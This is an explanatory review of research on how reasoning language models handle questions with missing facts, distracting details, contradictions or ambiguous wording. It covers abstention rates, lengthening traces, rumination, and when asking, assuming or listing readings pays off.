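Their best evidence comes from a simple classifier trained to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones using only a model's internal activations while it was reasoning. The classifier's accuracy rose steadily over the reasoning trace and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. This supports the view that the models detect the fault, though the weaker signal early on qualifies the idea that they do so almost at once. The signal may have taken longer to develop because the problems were harder than Fan and colleagues' grade-school ones.

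### How large the effect is in other models

Later measurements agree that missing facts tend to lengthen reasoning, but the size of the effect varies greatly.

| Source | Model | Questions | Complete → flawed (tokens) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Grade-school | 1,226 → 3,246 | 2.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Elementary | 613 → 1,829 | 3.0 |
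| Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Competition | 3,446 → 5,088 | 1.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Elementary | 877 → 1,279 | 1.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Competition | 3,768 → 3,713 | 1.0 |

For both of Liu and colleagues' models, the ratio was higher on easy problems, partly because a hard problem needs a long trace even when no fact is missing, so the same amount of deliberation adds proportionally less. The token limit probably also hides some of the difference, because it cuts off the longest traces. The elementary rows are the relevant ones for simple arithmetic, and they show that all five models Liu and colleagues tested wrote more when the question was flawed.

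Qwen3-14B also abstained on 82% of the flawed elementary problems, compared with 31% for the older model. The instructions explicitly allowed both models to say "I don't know", unlike those given to Fan and colleagues' models. Still, the difference between two models with the same instructions suggests that R1's 16.5% is not typical of reasoning models.

In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) put errors into the premises instead of removing facts, and found longer responses. They attribute the extra text to repeated attempts to resolve the conflict. However, Xie and colleagues report that some models do not write longer traces on ill-posed questions.

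*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent confirmation and the most modest. The study used grade-school problems with one variable removed and a mixture of questions from AbstentionBench. Four small reasoning models averaged 1,055 tokens on answerable questions and 1,261 on unanswerable ones, about 20% more. In a broader comparison of seven models, the researchers estimated an 85% probability that unanswerable questions lead to longer traces, which is fairly weak evidence.

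Several differences in the set-up could explain why this 20% increase was so much smaller than the one Fan and colleagues found for R1. Half of the questions were not arithmetic problems with a missing number. The models used their default sampling settings instead of always choosing the most likely token. Most importantly, the prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to abstain and stop reasoning as soon as possible if it was. Given that instruction, even a 20% increase is surprising.

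The instruction should have been easy to follow, because the models had usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of the trace. The rest of the trace might contain useful checking, but it did not help the models abstain reliably. All of them abstained less accurately than people did.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also measured how long people take. They recruited 126 participants online and kept the results of the 83 who passed an attention check. For each question, participants chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then typed either the answer or what was missing. Total times did not differ detectably between answerable and unanswerable questions. On the mathematics problems, people were if anything slightly slower when there was an answer, which makes sense because they had to calculate it.

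The result shows that noticing a missing fact in such a problem doesn't have to take longer than solving the complete version. But people had an advantage, since they had seen examples of both kinds and had to choose between them before doing anything else. A model with the same two buttons might also be quicker.

### Whether models have lost critical thinking

Fan and colleagues interpret their results as a lack of critical thinking. They say the models can tell that a question is unsolvable but do not "dare" to abstain. A more charitable interpretation is that looking again is sensible, because an apparent gap is more likely to be the model's own misreading if nearly every exam question it has seen had an answer.

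A calculation with invented figures illustrates the extent of this defence. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 exam questions really lack a fact, and that the model doubts all of those but also wrongly doubts 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 questions. Five out of six doubts are then mistaken, and a model that abstained at the first doubt would leave 495 answerable questions unanswered. If each rereading clears up half of the mistaken doubts and none of the justified ones, only about 8 mistaken doubts remain after six rereadings, so more than nine in ten of the remaining doubts are justified.

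So faulty questions are rare enough to justify rereading a short problem several times, but not to justify the roughly 50 further steps R1 wrote after first raising the doubt, at least if the aim is to find out whether the question is faulty.

The model may instead be trying to work out the answer that the examiner had in mind. When every question has an answer, "I don't know" is never right, so it is better to guess. Gu and colleagues point out that the objectives used to train reasoning models often assume that a valid solution exists. On this view, R1's search for a plausible discount was a strategy that made sense in training but not for a question with a missing fact. In a fine-tuning experiment by Fan and colleagues, another model picked up the same habit from a few of R1's responses, which also suggests that the habit comes from training.

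Tsvilodub and colleagues told the models in the prompt that facts might be missing, but the models still wrote more on unanswerable questions. Expecting an answer to exist therefore cannot fully explain why they kept reasoning, unless training made that expectation too strong for a sentence in the prompt to override.

Alternatively, the length of a trace may have little to do with a judgement about the question. Palod and colleagues (2025), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that trace length often reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it needs. Questions with missing facts may produce long traces because they are unfamiliar. This explains γ and Ξ well, but it fits the grade-school problems less well because they differ from ordinary ones by only a single deleted number. Even there, though, the lack of any route to an answer may itself be unfamiliar.

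Whether models have *lost* critical thinking depends on what they were like before. Comparing R1 with GPT-4o does not settle this, because they come from different companies and differ in many ways besides reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared six reasoning models with conventional models from the same families. The conventional models did better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models did worse, which suggests that reasoning training made models less willing to abstain. The reasoning models still seem largely able to notice a missing fact, since most of them mention it early.

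## Odd, distracting or contradictory wording around a simple calculation

Many questions can be answered with a count or a few sums from the information given, but their wording makes the reader look for something more. Reasoning models often find the right answer early in the trace. Some then abandon it, and others keep checking whether the question has another meaning.

### Counting two pieces of fruit

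In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) generated 5,000 simple counting questions with distracting details. The answer is always 2. Half the questions include one to five irrelevant statements, about probabilities for example, and the other half include irrelevant Python code instead. One question says that you have an apple and an orange but don't know what type they are, and that according to a friend's riddle there is a 61% probability that they are exactly a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. It then asks how many fruits you have.

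The researchers gave these questions to nine reasoning models, all from 2025 or earlier, and compared short traces with long ones in two ways. In the "controlled" version, they set a token budget in the prompt and told the model to use all of it. For OpenAI's models, they changed the effort setting instead. In the "natural" version, they did not mention length in the prompt, drew five responses to each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest.

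With little or no reasoning, the models answered almost all the questions with probabilities correctly. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy on these questions fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. On the questions with code, it fell to about 80%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell the most. When it wasn't told how long to reason about questions with five irrelevant statements, it was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest.

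The table gives the direction in which accuracy moved as the traces got longer.

| Model | Probabilities, controlled | Probabilities, natural | Code, controlled | Code, natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | Down | Down | Down | Down |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Down | Down | Down | Unclear |
| o3-mini, o3 | Near perfect throughout | Near perfect throughout | Up | Mixed |
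| o4-mini | Up with several distractors | Slightly down with several distractors | Up | Down with three or more distractors |
| Qwen3-32B | Up, then level | Down with several distractors | Down | Slightly down |
| QwQ-32B | Up, then level | Down with several distractors | Level | Level |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Unclear | Down the most | Level | Slightly down |

OpenAI's models look best here in how their accuracy changes with more reasoning. On the questions with code, more reasoning helped them in the controlled version, but they were still less accurate than Claude Opus 4 was after its accuracy fell.

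Both ways of varying the length have a weakness. Ranking responses to the same question by length rules out differences in difficulty, but it can't show that length caused the errors, because going wrong may itself make a model write more. Setting the length in the prompt avoids this problem, but demanding thousands of tokens also implies that the question is hard. Gema and colleagues therefore ran a third version, in which they gave the model a token budget but told it that it didn't need to use all of it. On the probability questions, the Claude models still became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, so the effect looks real for them.

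This is less certain for R1, because the large drop appears only in the natural version. The researchers also used a copy of R1 compressed to 4 bits per weight, and compression may itself make a model question the wording, as it did for the 3-bit copy that began to question what "eight-digit" meant.

### What makes a detail distracting

Claude Opus 4 lost track of the right answer in one of its reasoning traces. In the question, you have a board game and a video game, with a 13% probability that they come from abroad and a 61% probability about who gave them to you. A friend adds that you are highly unlikely to have more than 38 games, and that the number is very probably divisible by 2. Without a reasoning trace, Opus 4 answered 2 and noted that 2 is even and well below 38.

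With a budget of 16,384 tokens, the model also reached 2 early on and wrote that it was overcomplicating the problem. It then wrote that such precise percentages might be a hint, and calculated that 13 × 2 is 26, an even number below 38. Later in the trace it returned to the straightforward reading and got 2 again. Its final answer was 26, on the grounds that the word "calculate" suggested doing something with the numbers.

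This is a bad answer, but the suspicion behind it is partly reasonable. People usually mention an upper limit of 38 because the total is in doubt, and "you have a board game and a video game" does not strictly rule out other games. A reader who assumes that every sentence is there for a reason will look for a use for the 38. Gema and colleagues observed that models tried to use all the information in the prompt, and they consider this habit desirable in many settings.

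Irrelevant text lowers accuracy much less when it doesn't look like part of the calculation. The researchers tested three models on versions of the fruit question with added remarks about philosophy, people who overestimate their own skill, and language models that agree with their users. Accuracy fell by at most about two points. One remark included a percentage and a wrong total of four items, so the presence of numbers can't fully explain why other irrelevant text lowers accuracy more. The three models also held steady on grade-school problems with easy irrelevant details added, and their traces stayed below 1,000 tokens.

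The fruit questions are artificial, and their stock sentences about probabilities might confuse a model in ways ordinary prose would not. To check this, Gema and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 200 questions with more natural distractions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 still became less accurate with larger reasoning budgets.

A familiar opening can mislead a model as much as an irrelevant detail can. Another set of 812 questions is worded like well-known puzzles but has trivial answers. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two of the n people in a room share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. The expected answer is 1. The models' traces typically began with the resemblance to the birthday paradox, and the models then tried to apply its mathematics.

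In the controlled version of this test, adding irrelevant statements tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues explain that the additions made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so the model answered the question as written. That seems plausible, but 50.7% is the probability for exactly 23 people, so a sensible reader could suspect that the asker meant "people" instead of "rooms". Google DeepMind used a similar question on a recruitment page to screen out applicants who relied on language models, and a careful human applicant might have hesitated over it too.

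The balance between reasoning and answering directly looks different outside arithmetic. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added short background notes to 6,828 school science questions and tested two small models with and without reasoning traces. Some notes were on topic but irrelevant to the answer, and others were false. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B.

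| Added notes | Without a trace | With a trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.4% | 96.2% |
| Two irrelevant | 86.2% | 94.9% |
| Two false | 74.9% | 77.0% |

False notes also led to the longest responses, perhaps because the model tried to reconcile them with what it had learned in training. Zhao and colleagues call the reasoning trace a double-edged sword because false notes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 19 points with the trace and by only 11 without it. But Qwen3-8B was still more accurate with the trace in every condition. Tencent's Hunyuan-7B did worse with the trace only when both notes were false, and then by about one point. On the fruit questions, by contrast, direct answers were already almost always right, so reasoning could hardly improve on them.

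### When the facts do not fit together

In one math problem, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds of it on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives a daughter $700, which leaves $800. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) changes the quarter to three quarters, which leaves $500 before the gift and −$200 after it. In the paper's illustration, a conventional model reports −$200 and stops. A reasoning model calculates, apologises, tries again and double-checks, in a trace printed with 14,188 tokens cut.

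Ma and colleagues want a model to point out that such a problem is unreasonable. This example is mild, because people can spend more than they earn. A model could answer "Zaid is $200 short", which would also point out the oddity.

The full test contains 1,129 problems, each paired with a reasonable original. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to make small changes to existing problems, and people then checked that each result was flawed but still read naturally. By the shares given for each source, about 39% of the problems rest on an incorrect assumption, 29% contradict themselves and 15% misuse units. Only about 12% lack a fact, and the remaining 6% describe situations that make no sense in the real world. (The totals in the paper are different because they give equal weight to a source with 682 problems and one with 19.)

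DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model, graded the responses. A response scored 1 if it identified the flaw, explained it and proposed a valid fix, and 0.5 if it detected the flaw only partly or vaguely. The reasoning models did best. Grok-3 averaged 0.89 and R1 0.82, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for DeepSeek-V3 itself. The comparison between R1 and DeepSeek-V3 is the most informative because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. But R1 had an advantage because it had helped write the flaws.

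This result seems to conflict with the missing-premise experiments, in which R1 abstained only a third as often as GPT-4o. The kind of flaw probably explains part of the difference. A contradiction or an absurd quantity, such as Zaid's −$200, often appears only during the calculation, so a model that works through the problem is more likely to find it. A missing fact produces no such strange result. The grading also differed, since Ma and colleagues gave half marks for a vague objection, while Fan and colleagues looked only at how the response ended.

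The reasoning models detected the flaws better, but they also reconsidered more often. Ma and colleagues counted phrases such as "rethink" and "I misunderstood", and found that reasoning models used them far more often on the flawed problems than on the originals. Conventional models showed no such pattern. The researchers also report that responses to flawed problems became more repetitive and less varied in vocabulary, especially for reasoning models. Both results could come partly from the responses being longer, because longer texts contain more repeated ten-token sequences and tend to score lower on the study's measure of variety.

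When Ma and colleagues showed models short absurd phrases on their own, such as "there are 2.5 people", both conventional and reasoning models usually recognised them as nonsense, though models trained specifically on mathematics did worse. The models' difficulty therefore doesn't seem to come from not knowing what is absurd.

People can also exploit this behaviour by writing incoherent maths problems to run up a model's costs. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report that such problems made responses up to 26.1 times as long on the MATH collection.

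A model may also create the contradiction itself. One puzzle in *SCoRE*, a test of everyday reasoning (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has four numbered photos of a leather jacket, a carnation, a birdcage and a bunch of coriander. According to two clues, the item in photo 3 has white flowers and is not a "flower or grass". The intended answer is coriander, which has small white flowers. OpenAI's o1-preview recognised that coriander has white flowers but had classed it as "Grass/Herb", so the second clue appeared to rule it out. The model then suggested that the birdcage might be decorated with white flowers, put the birdcage in photo 3, and got the puzzle wrong.

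Zhan and colleagues present this as overthinking, and suggest that training for logical consistency leads models to miss obvious solutions. After a questionable classification, o1-preview invented the far-fetched decorated birdcage to keep every clue true. It would have done better to go back and question the classification, though "flower or grass" is an odd category in English, and a reader could easily take it to include a herb.

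This is also a single case. Zhan and colleagues say in their discussion that the conventional model qwen-max solved the puzzle, but their printed example attributes the correct answer to Llama 3.3. Over the whole test, o1-preview gained much more on other questions than it lost through any far-fetched readings. It was the most accurate of the 13 models at 69.8%, while qwen-max scored 44.5%.

### Rereading wording that is already clear

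Some models look for a second meaning even when nothing in the question suggests one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a study of R1's reasoning, includes R1's trace for a grade-school problem that begins "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber." The total is 2 + 1 = 3 bolts. R1 got 3 on its first pass by reading "half that much" as half of the blue fiber. It then rechecked that reading, considered whether the phrase could mean half of something else, reread the question, and considered half of the total, returning to 3 each time.

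The sum takes up very little of this text, whereas QwQ's response to 2 + 3 mostly repeated the calculation. Each time, R1 returned to the one phrase in the robe problem that refers back to another.

Marjanović and colleagues call this habit rumination. They divide R1's traces into four stages, in which the model restates the problem, works through it to a first answer, reconsiders that answer in one or more cycles, and announces a final decision. They had GPT-4o label the stages in 400 traces, 100 from each of four tasks, and checked the labels themselves. R1 used about the same amount of text to restate the problem in all four tasks, but the amount it used to reconsider its answer varied most. The first cycle was usually the longest, and many of the later, shorter ones returned to an interpretation R1 had already examined.

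Returning to an old interpretation can introduce errors as well as waste tokens. In one problem, eight people sit at a round table, and Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. R1 first treated the three as a block and correctly found 720 arrangements. It then fixed Pierre's seat, put Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, and got 240. This changed the meaning of "together" by requiring Pierre to sit in the middle. He could also sit at either end of the trio, and three times 240 is 720. In its thirteenth cycle, R1 was still getting 240 and had not settled which answer was correct, and in its twentieth it got 480, which is also wrong.

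The researchers measured rumination across many traces by counting repeated five-word sequences and calculating how varied the vocabulary was. By both measures, rumination increased with the difficulty of the mathematics problem. They pick up repeated calculations as well as repeated readings of the problem, so they can't show how much of the rumination was about wording.

Marjanović and colleagues also tested R1 on sentences that mislead people. Garden-path sentences lead the reader into a wrong analysis at first, as in "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. Comparative illusions, such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", seem fine until one tries to say what they mean. R1 wrote longer traces for the sentences that people find harder, which resembles human reading. But it also wrote excessively long, looping traces for the simple control sentences, which people read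 without noticing any difficulty.

The control sentences matter more here than the difficult ones. A longer trace for "The old man the boat" is reasonable because the sentence is hard to parse. But if a model also keeps rereading plain sentences, a long trace is poor evidence that it has found something wrong with the wording.

R1 may also reason about the person who wrote the prompt. When the text it received contradicted what it had learned in training, it usually noted the conflict and followed the text, but only after using tokens to consider what the user might have intended. In a later comparison on mathematics problems, Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasoned much like R1, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b followed a very different pattern.

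None of these experiments measures how long models deliberate over typos, greetings or bare fragments such as "7 + 5 =". The nearest evidence comes from two older tests that Gema and colleagues reran on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. In one, the model must repeat an ungrammatical sentence exactly, and longer reasoning made all three models more accurate. In the other, a familiar symbol is given a new value, such as π = 462, and longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 but made little difference to o3 and o4-mini. However, both tests include instructions on how to treat the oddity, which a question like "Waht is 7 pluss 5" lacks.

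QwQ's response to 2 + 3 is again the closest comparison for the fragment "7 + 5 =". The fragment has even less to interpret, with no story, no spare numbers and no "half that much", so a long trace for it would probably consist mostly of recomputation. A greeting such as "hi" contains nothing to compute, so a long trace there could only be about what the user wants. These are guesses, but they would be easy to test by sending a model the same sum as a full sentence, as a fragment and with two typos, many times each, and counting the lines that discuss the wording.

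## Requests with more than one reasonable reading

An ambiguous question has an answer under each reading, unlike a question with a missing fact, and the difficulty is choosing between the readings. Suppose someone asks a film database to show "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Either list is easy to produce, but the second is longer because it includes horror films with any budget.

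The example comes from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025). A model can assume one interpretation, ask the user which is right, or list the interpretations and answer each one. Deliberating over the wording is worthwhile only if it helps the model choose among these responses or find the right reading.

### What assuming, asking and listing cost

The figures in this example are invented. Someone asks "What is half of 6 plus 4?" A model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the reading whose answer is 7, and 0.1 to the reading whose answer is 5. Answering a clarifying question causes the user 1 unit of trouble, and reading a second answer causes 0.2. The trouble caused by a wrong answer depends on what the number is for. It might be 1 unit if the user notices at once and corrects the model, 5 if the user hands the answer in as homework, and 50 if the user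 cuts an expensive cable to that length.

| Response | Corrected at once (1) | Homework (5) | Cable (50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume 7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give both answers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the user can easily correct a mistake, the model should assume 7. For the homework and the cable, giving both answers has the lowest expected loss. But if the model has to cut the cable itself, it must choose one length, so it can only assume or ask. Assuming has an expected loss of 0.1 times the loss from a mistake, and asking has a loss of 1, so the model should ask if the loss from a mistake is more than 10.

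Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. Let b(θ) be the probability of reading θ, and U(θ, a) the benefit of action a if θ is what the user meant. The value of acting now is that of the best available action:

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

The value of a question is the average value of acting after the user's reply, minus V(b), the value of acting now. The model should ask only if the question's value is larger than the penalty for asking. In the cable example, acting now is worth −5 and acting after a clear reply is worth 0, so the question is worth 5. The penalty is 1, so the model should ask.

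Dong and colleagues applied this rule by having a language model estimate the probabilities and simulate the user's replies. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. Across a range of penalties for asking a question, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Telling a model to ask when needed gave inconsistent results. However, the rule depends on the estimated probabilities, and the models' estimates were less reliable for medical diagnoses than for guessing animals. A model that is wrongly 99% sure of a reading will not ask, even when a mistake would be serious.

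People's choices follow roughly the same logic. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenes such as a bar where a customer asks "What drinks do you have?" When the customer's taste was uncertain, participants tended to list everything if the menu was short and were more likely to ask a question if it was long. When the menu was long but the customer almost certainly preferred soft drinks, more participants named only the soft drinks.

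In a second experiment, participants rated how likely they were to ask a question after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The average rating was about 20 points higher (out of 100) with two cabinets than with one, but no higher with three than with two. It was only four or five points higher when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People seem to consider the stakes, but less than the calculation above suggests.

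A model may not need to ask a clarifying question if the user can correct its answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) count what a model would learn from a correction as part of the value of answering immediately. When simulated users could correct wrong answers, this method asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges overall, even counting the corrections. The other methods tested needed more exchanges.

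### Models that recognise ambiguity but do not ask

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models notice ambiguity and whether they act on it. They used 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from AmbigQA, a collection based on real search queries. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played Annie in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. They tested ten older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, none of which writes a reasoning trace.

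The models answered the questions in one setting and judged whether each question was ambiguous in another. Su and Cardie then used another model to check whether the answers contained a clarifying question. The table shows results for six of the models when they were given no background text.

| Model | Judges ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judges clear questions ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
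| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Nine of the ten models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions, but none asked a clarifying question about more than 4.9% of them. When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages, the models asked just as rarely or less often.

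The models are worse at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. The gap between these two rates measures how well a model tells the questions apart. It was at most about 24 percentage points, and under 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. If these models asked for clarification whenever they judged a question ambiguous, most of them would also ask about a large share of the clear questions.

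The check on the answers also had no category for a reply that lists several readings, so a model that named all three actresses would have counted as simply answering. This probably does not explain much of the result. Saparina and Lapata looked for such replies from another model, Qwen3-4B, and found that under an ordinary prompt it never asked for clarification or acknowledged an ambiguity in any other way.

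### Asking compared with assuming

Asking the user too many questions also causes problems. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe each ambiguous request by its decision points, the separate choices that determine what the user wants. For example, a request about the performance of senior employees leaves open how to measure performance, whether seniority means age, rank or joining date, and where to set the cutoff.

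They had models talk to a simulated user with a fixed preference at each decision point. The user reveals a preference only if the model asks about it or gets it wrong. If the model asks about anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgement. Dutta and colleagues count wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions, and call a conversation clean if it has none of these. (Irrelevant questions count for more later in a conversation, when less remains to settle.)

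The table shows averages per conversation for GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA and on nvBench 2.0, a set of requests for charts. The tuned prompt is one the researchers revised after reviewing mistakes in 600 conversations.

| Test | Prompt | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmbigQA | No guidance | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
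| AmbigQA | Ask if ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| AmbigQA | Tuned | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |
| nvBench 2.0 | No guidance | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19.9% |
| nvBench 2.0 | Ask if ambiguous | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 29.6% |
| nvBench 2.0 | Tuned | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 32.0% |

Without guidance, GPT-5.4 nearly always answered straight away. When told to ask clarifying questions, it made far fewer wrong assumptions on AmbigQA, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2 and accuracy fell slightly. Some of the extra questions resemble overthinking that takes place in the conversation with the user. Models asked users to confirm readings that the models had already inferred correctly. After a user explained what "why" meant in a question, one model split that meaning into finer and finer variants and asked about those too.

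These results make assuming look worse than it is in practice, because the test gives each reading equal weight. Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 AmbigQA questions into 3,649 cases, one for each reading. A model that always assumes a single reading is right in at most 31% of those cases, which is almost exactly GPT-5.4's clean rate without guidance. If nine in ten real users mean the most likely reading, as in the example of "half of 6 plus 4", a model that always assumes that reading would be right 90% of the time.

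Assuming becomes riskier as decision points accumulate. If a model has a 70% chance of guessing each preference correctly, it has only a 34% chance of guessing all three correctly. Listing the readings also gets harder, since three choices with two options each make eight readings, while asking takes only three questions. In the experiments, wrong assumptions rose with the number of decision points under every prompt. Irrelevant questions became slightly rarer, presumably because there was more to ask about. Repeated questions became more common, mainly on AmbigQA. Most requests in these tests have only one or two decision points, so there is less evidence about requests with more.

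### Training a model to list the readings

Dutta and colleagues did not test replies that list answers to more than one reading of a request. They treat each listed answer as a separate assumption, as if the model had made several attempts. This seems too harsh, because reading a second answer in the same reply takes much less effort than another round of conversation.

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to list up to five readings of a question with an answer to each. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For an ambiguous question, the score is the share of valid answers that the model finds, so giving one of the two valid film lists scores 1/2. For a clear question, the score is the share of the model's answers that are correct, so giving the correct answer but adding a spurious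 second reading also scores 1/2. The training needs only questions with their valid answers, so nobody has to write out the readings.

The table shows how often models found every valid answer to ambiguous database requests. The trained model's training data included other requests from Ambrosia but none from AmbiQT. All the models had instructions to look for several readings.

| Model | Ambrosia | AmbiQT |
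| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning trace | 18.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning model | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 16.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 74.1% | 49.1% |

The 74.1% partly reflects training on the same kind of request. On AmbiQT, which gives a fairer comparison, the trained model's lead over a model almost 60 times its size is much smaller but still substantial.

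Saparina and Lapata sampled ten answers from the untrained model for each ambiguous Ambrosia request, using an ordinary prompt. The answers to a given request almost always followed the same reading, and together they never covered all the valid answers.

The trained model gives too many answers when a question is clear. On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, it included the correct answer for 91% of the clear questions, but only 41% of the answers it gave to them were correct. The training data had been rebalanced to contain three ambiguous questions for every clear one. Without this rebalancing, the share of correct answers on clear questions rose from 41% to 82%, but the share of ambiguous questions for which the model found every answer fell from 61% to 16%.

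Saparina and Lapata also compared listing with asking an open-ended clarifying question. Their best version that asked covered all the valid answers to 63.4% of the ambiguous Ambrosia requests, compared with 74.1% for listing. The comparison put asking at a disadvantage, because they had trained the model to list but not to ask, and some failures came from a simulated user that missed a plausible reply.

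They also make a better argument for listing: the user may not know enough to answer a clarifying question. In one example, a passage names several states that ruled Silesia, and someone asks which state ruled it besides Bohemia. A person who hasn't read the passage can't say which century they mean, but can easily pick from three dated answers. Listing works only when there are few readings. About 7% of AmbigQA questions have more than five, and one has 41. Saparina and Lapata recommend asking the user to clarify such questions.

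### Ambiguity in the middle of a longer task

Users can often tell when a model has answered the wrong reading of a short question, but they may not notice the same mistake in a task with several steps. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a test of 211 search tasks, mostly in Chinese, with 463 points where the wording is ambiguous or factually wrong. If the model asks a well-aimed question, a simulated user provides a decisive clue.

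One task starts from an award-winning game by Pathea Games, which could be *My Time at Portia* or *My Time at Sandrock*. The model has to find the publisher of the game's predecessor, then another award-winning game by that publisher, and finally a date connected with this other game. If the model silently chooses *Portia*, it can still find a publisher and continue, but every later step concerns the wrong game and no search result reveals the error.

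Tao and colleagues ran the models at their highest effort settings. The most accurate, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, completed 43.1% of the tasks, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 40.8%. On clear versions of the questions, they scored 71.4% and 81.0%, so the unclear wording accounts for much of the difficulty. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

The researchers then compared how nine models handled 146 ambiguous points that all nine had reached. When a model searched and then asked the user, it got past the point 93.4% of the time. The rate was 56.5% when it guessed after at most three searches and 51.9% when it guessed after more than three.

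The models chose when to ask, so these figures don't prove that asking caused the whole difference. But the difference is large, and a clue from the user is an obvious explanation. The lower success rate after many searches is less informative, because models probably search more when a point is harder. Still, the extra searches did not make up for the missing clue.

### When more reasoning pays

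Reasoning about an ambiguous question has a downside, just as asking the user does. In the "half of 6 plus 4" example, suppose every 1,000 tokens of reasoning adds a loss of 0.1 units. For the homework, assuming 7 immediately has an expected loss of 0.5. If a model uses 5,000 tokens going back and forth and still gives the readings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it adds another 0.5 without becoming more certain of what the user meant.

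Reasoning can change the probabilities if the prompt contains a clue that the model has not yet used. For example, the user might have mentioned earlier that two people are sharing 6 apples and 4 pears, which suggests the answer is 5. Suppose such a clue makes the model 99% sure of one reading, whichever it is. For the homework, the expected loss from a mistake falls from 0.5 to 0.05, which easily justifies using 1,000 tokens. For the cable, the model would otherwise ask, at a loss of 1. With the clue, it can act at an expected loss of 0.5, an improvement of 0.5 before counting the tokens.

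Reasoning that changes the probabilities only slightly may be useless. If further reasoning could only move the 0.9 to 0.85 or 0.95, the model would still answer 7 to the homework question.

The task about Pathea Games seems to contain an unused clue of this kind. The question describes the game as a sequel, and *Sandrock* is the sequel to *Portia*, so a model that reread the wording could choose correctly without asking. Using a few hundred tokens to reread is worthwhile if it prevents a mistake that would ruin every later step. Saparina and Lapata also found that their trained model sometimes failed because it ignored earlier turns of the conversation, and rereading would have helped there too.

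Longer traces do not reliably bring this benefit. In a later version of their study, Saparina and Lapata ran GPT-5.4 on Ambrosia at three effort settings. It found every valid answer for 8.4% of ambiguous requests at low effort and 16.0% at high effort, but the share of its answers that were valid fell from 53.2% to 45.7%. On Abg-CoQA, smaller reasoning models often stuck to a single reading throughout long traces.

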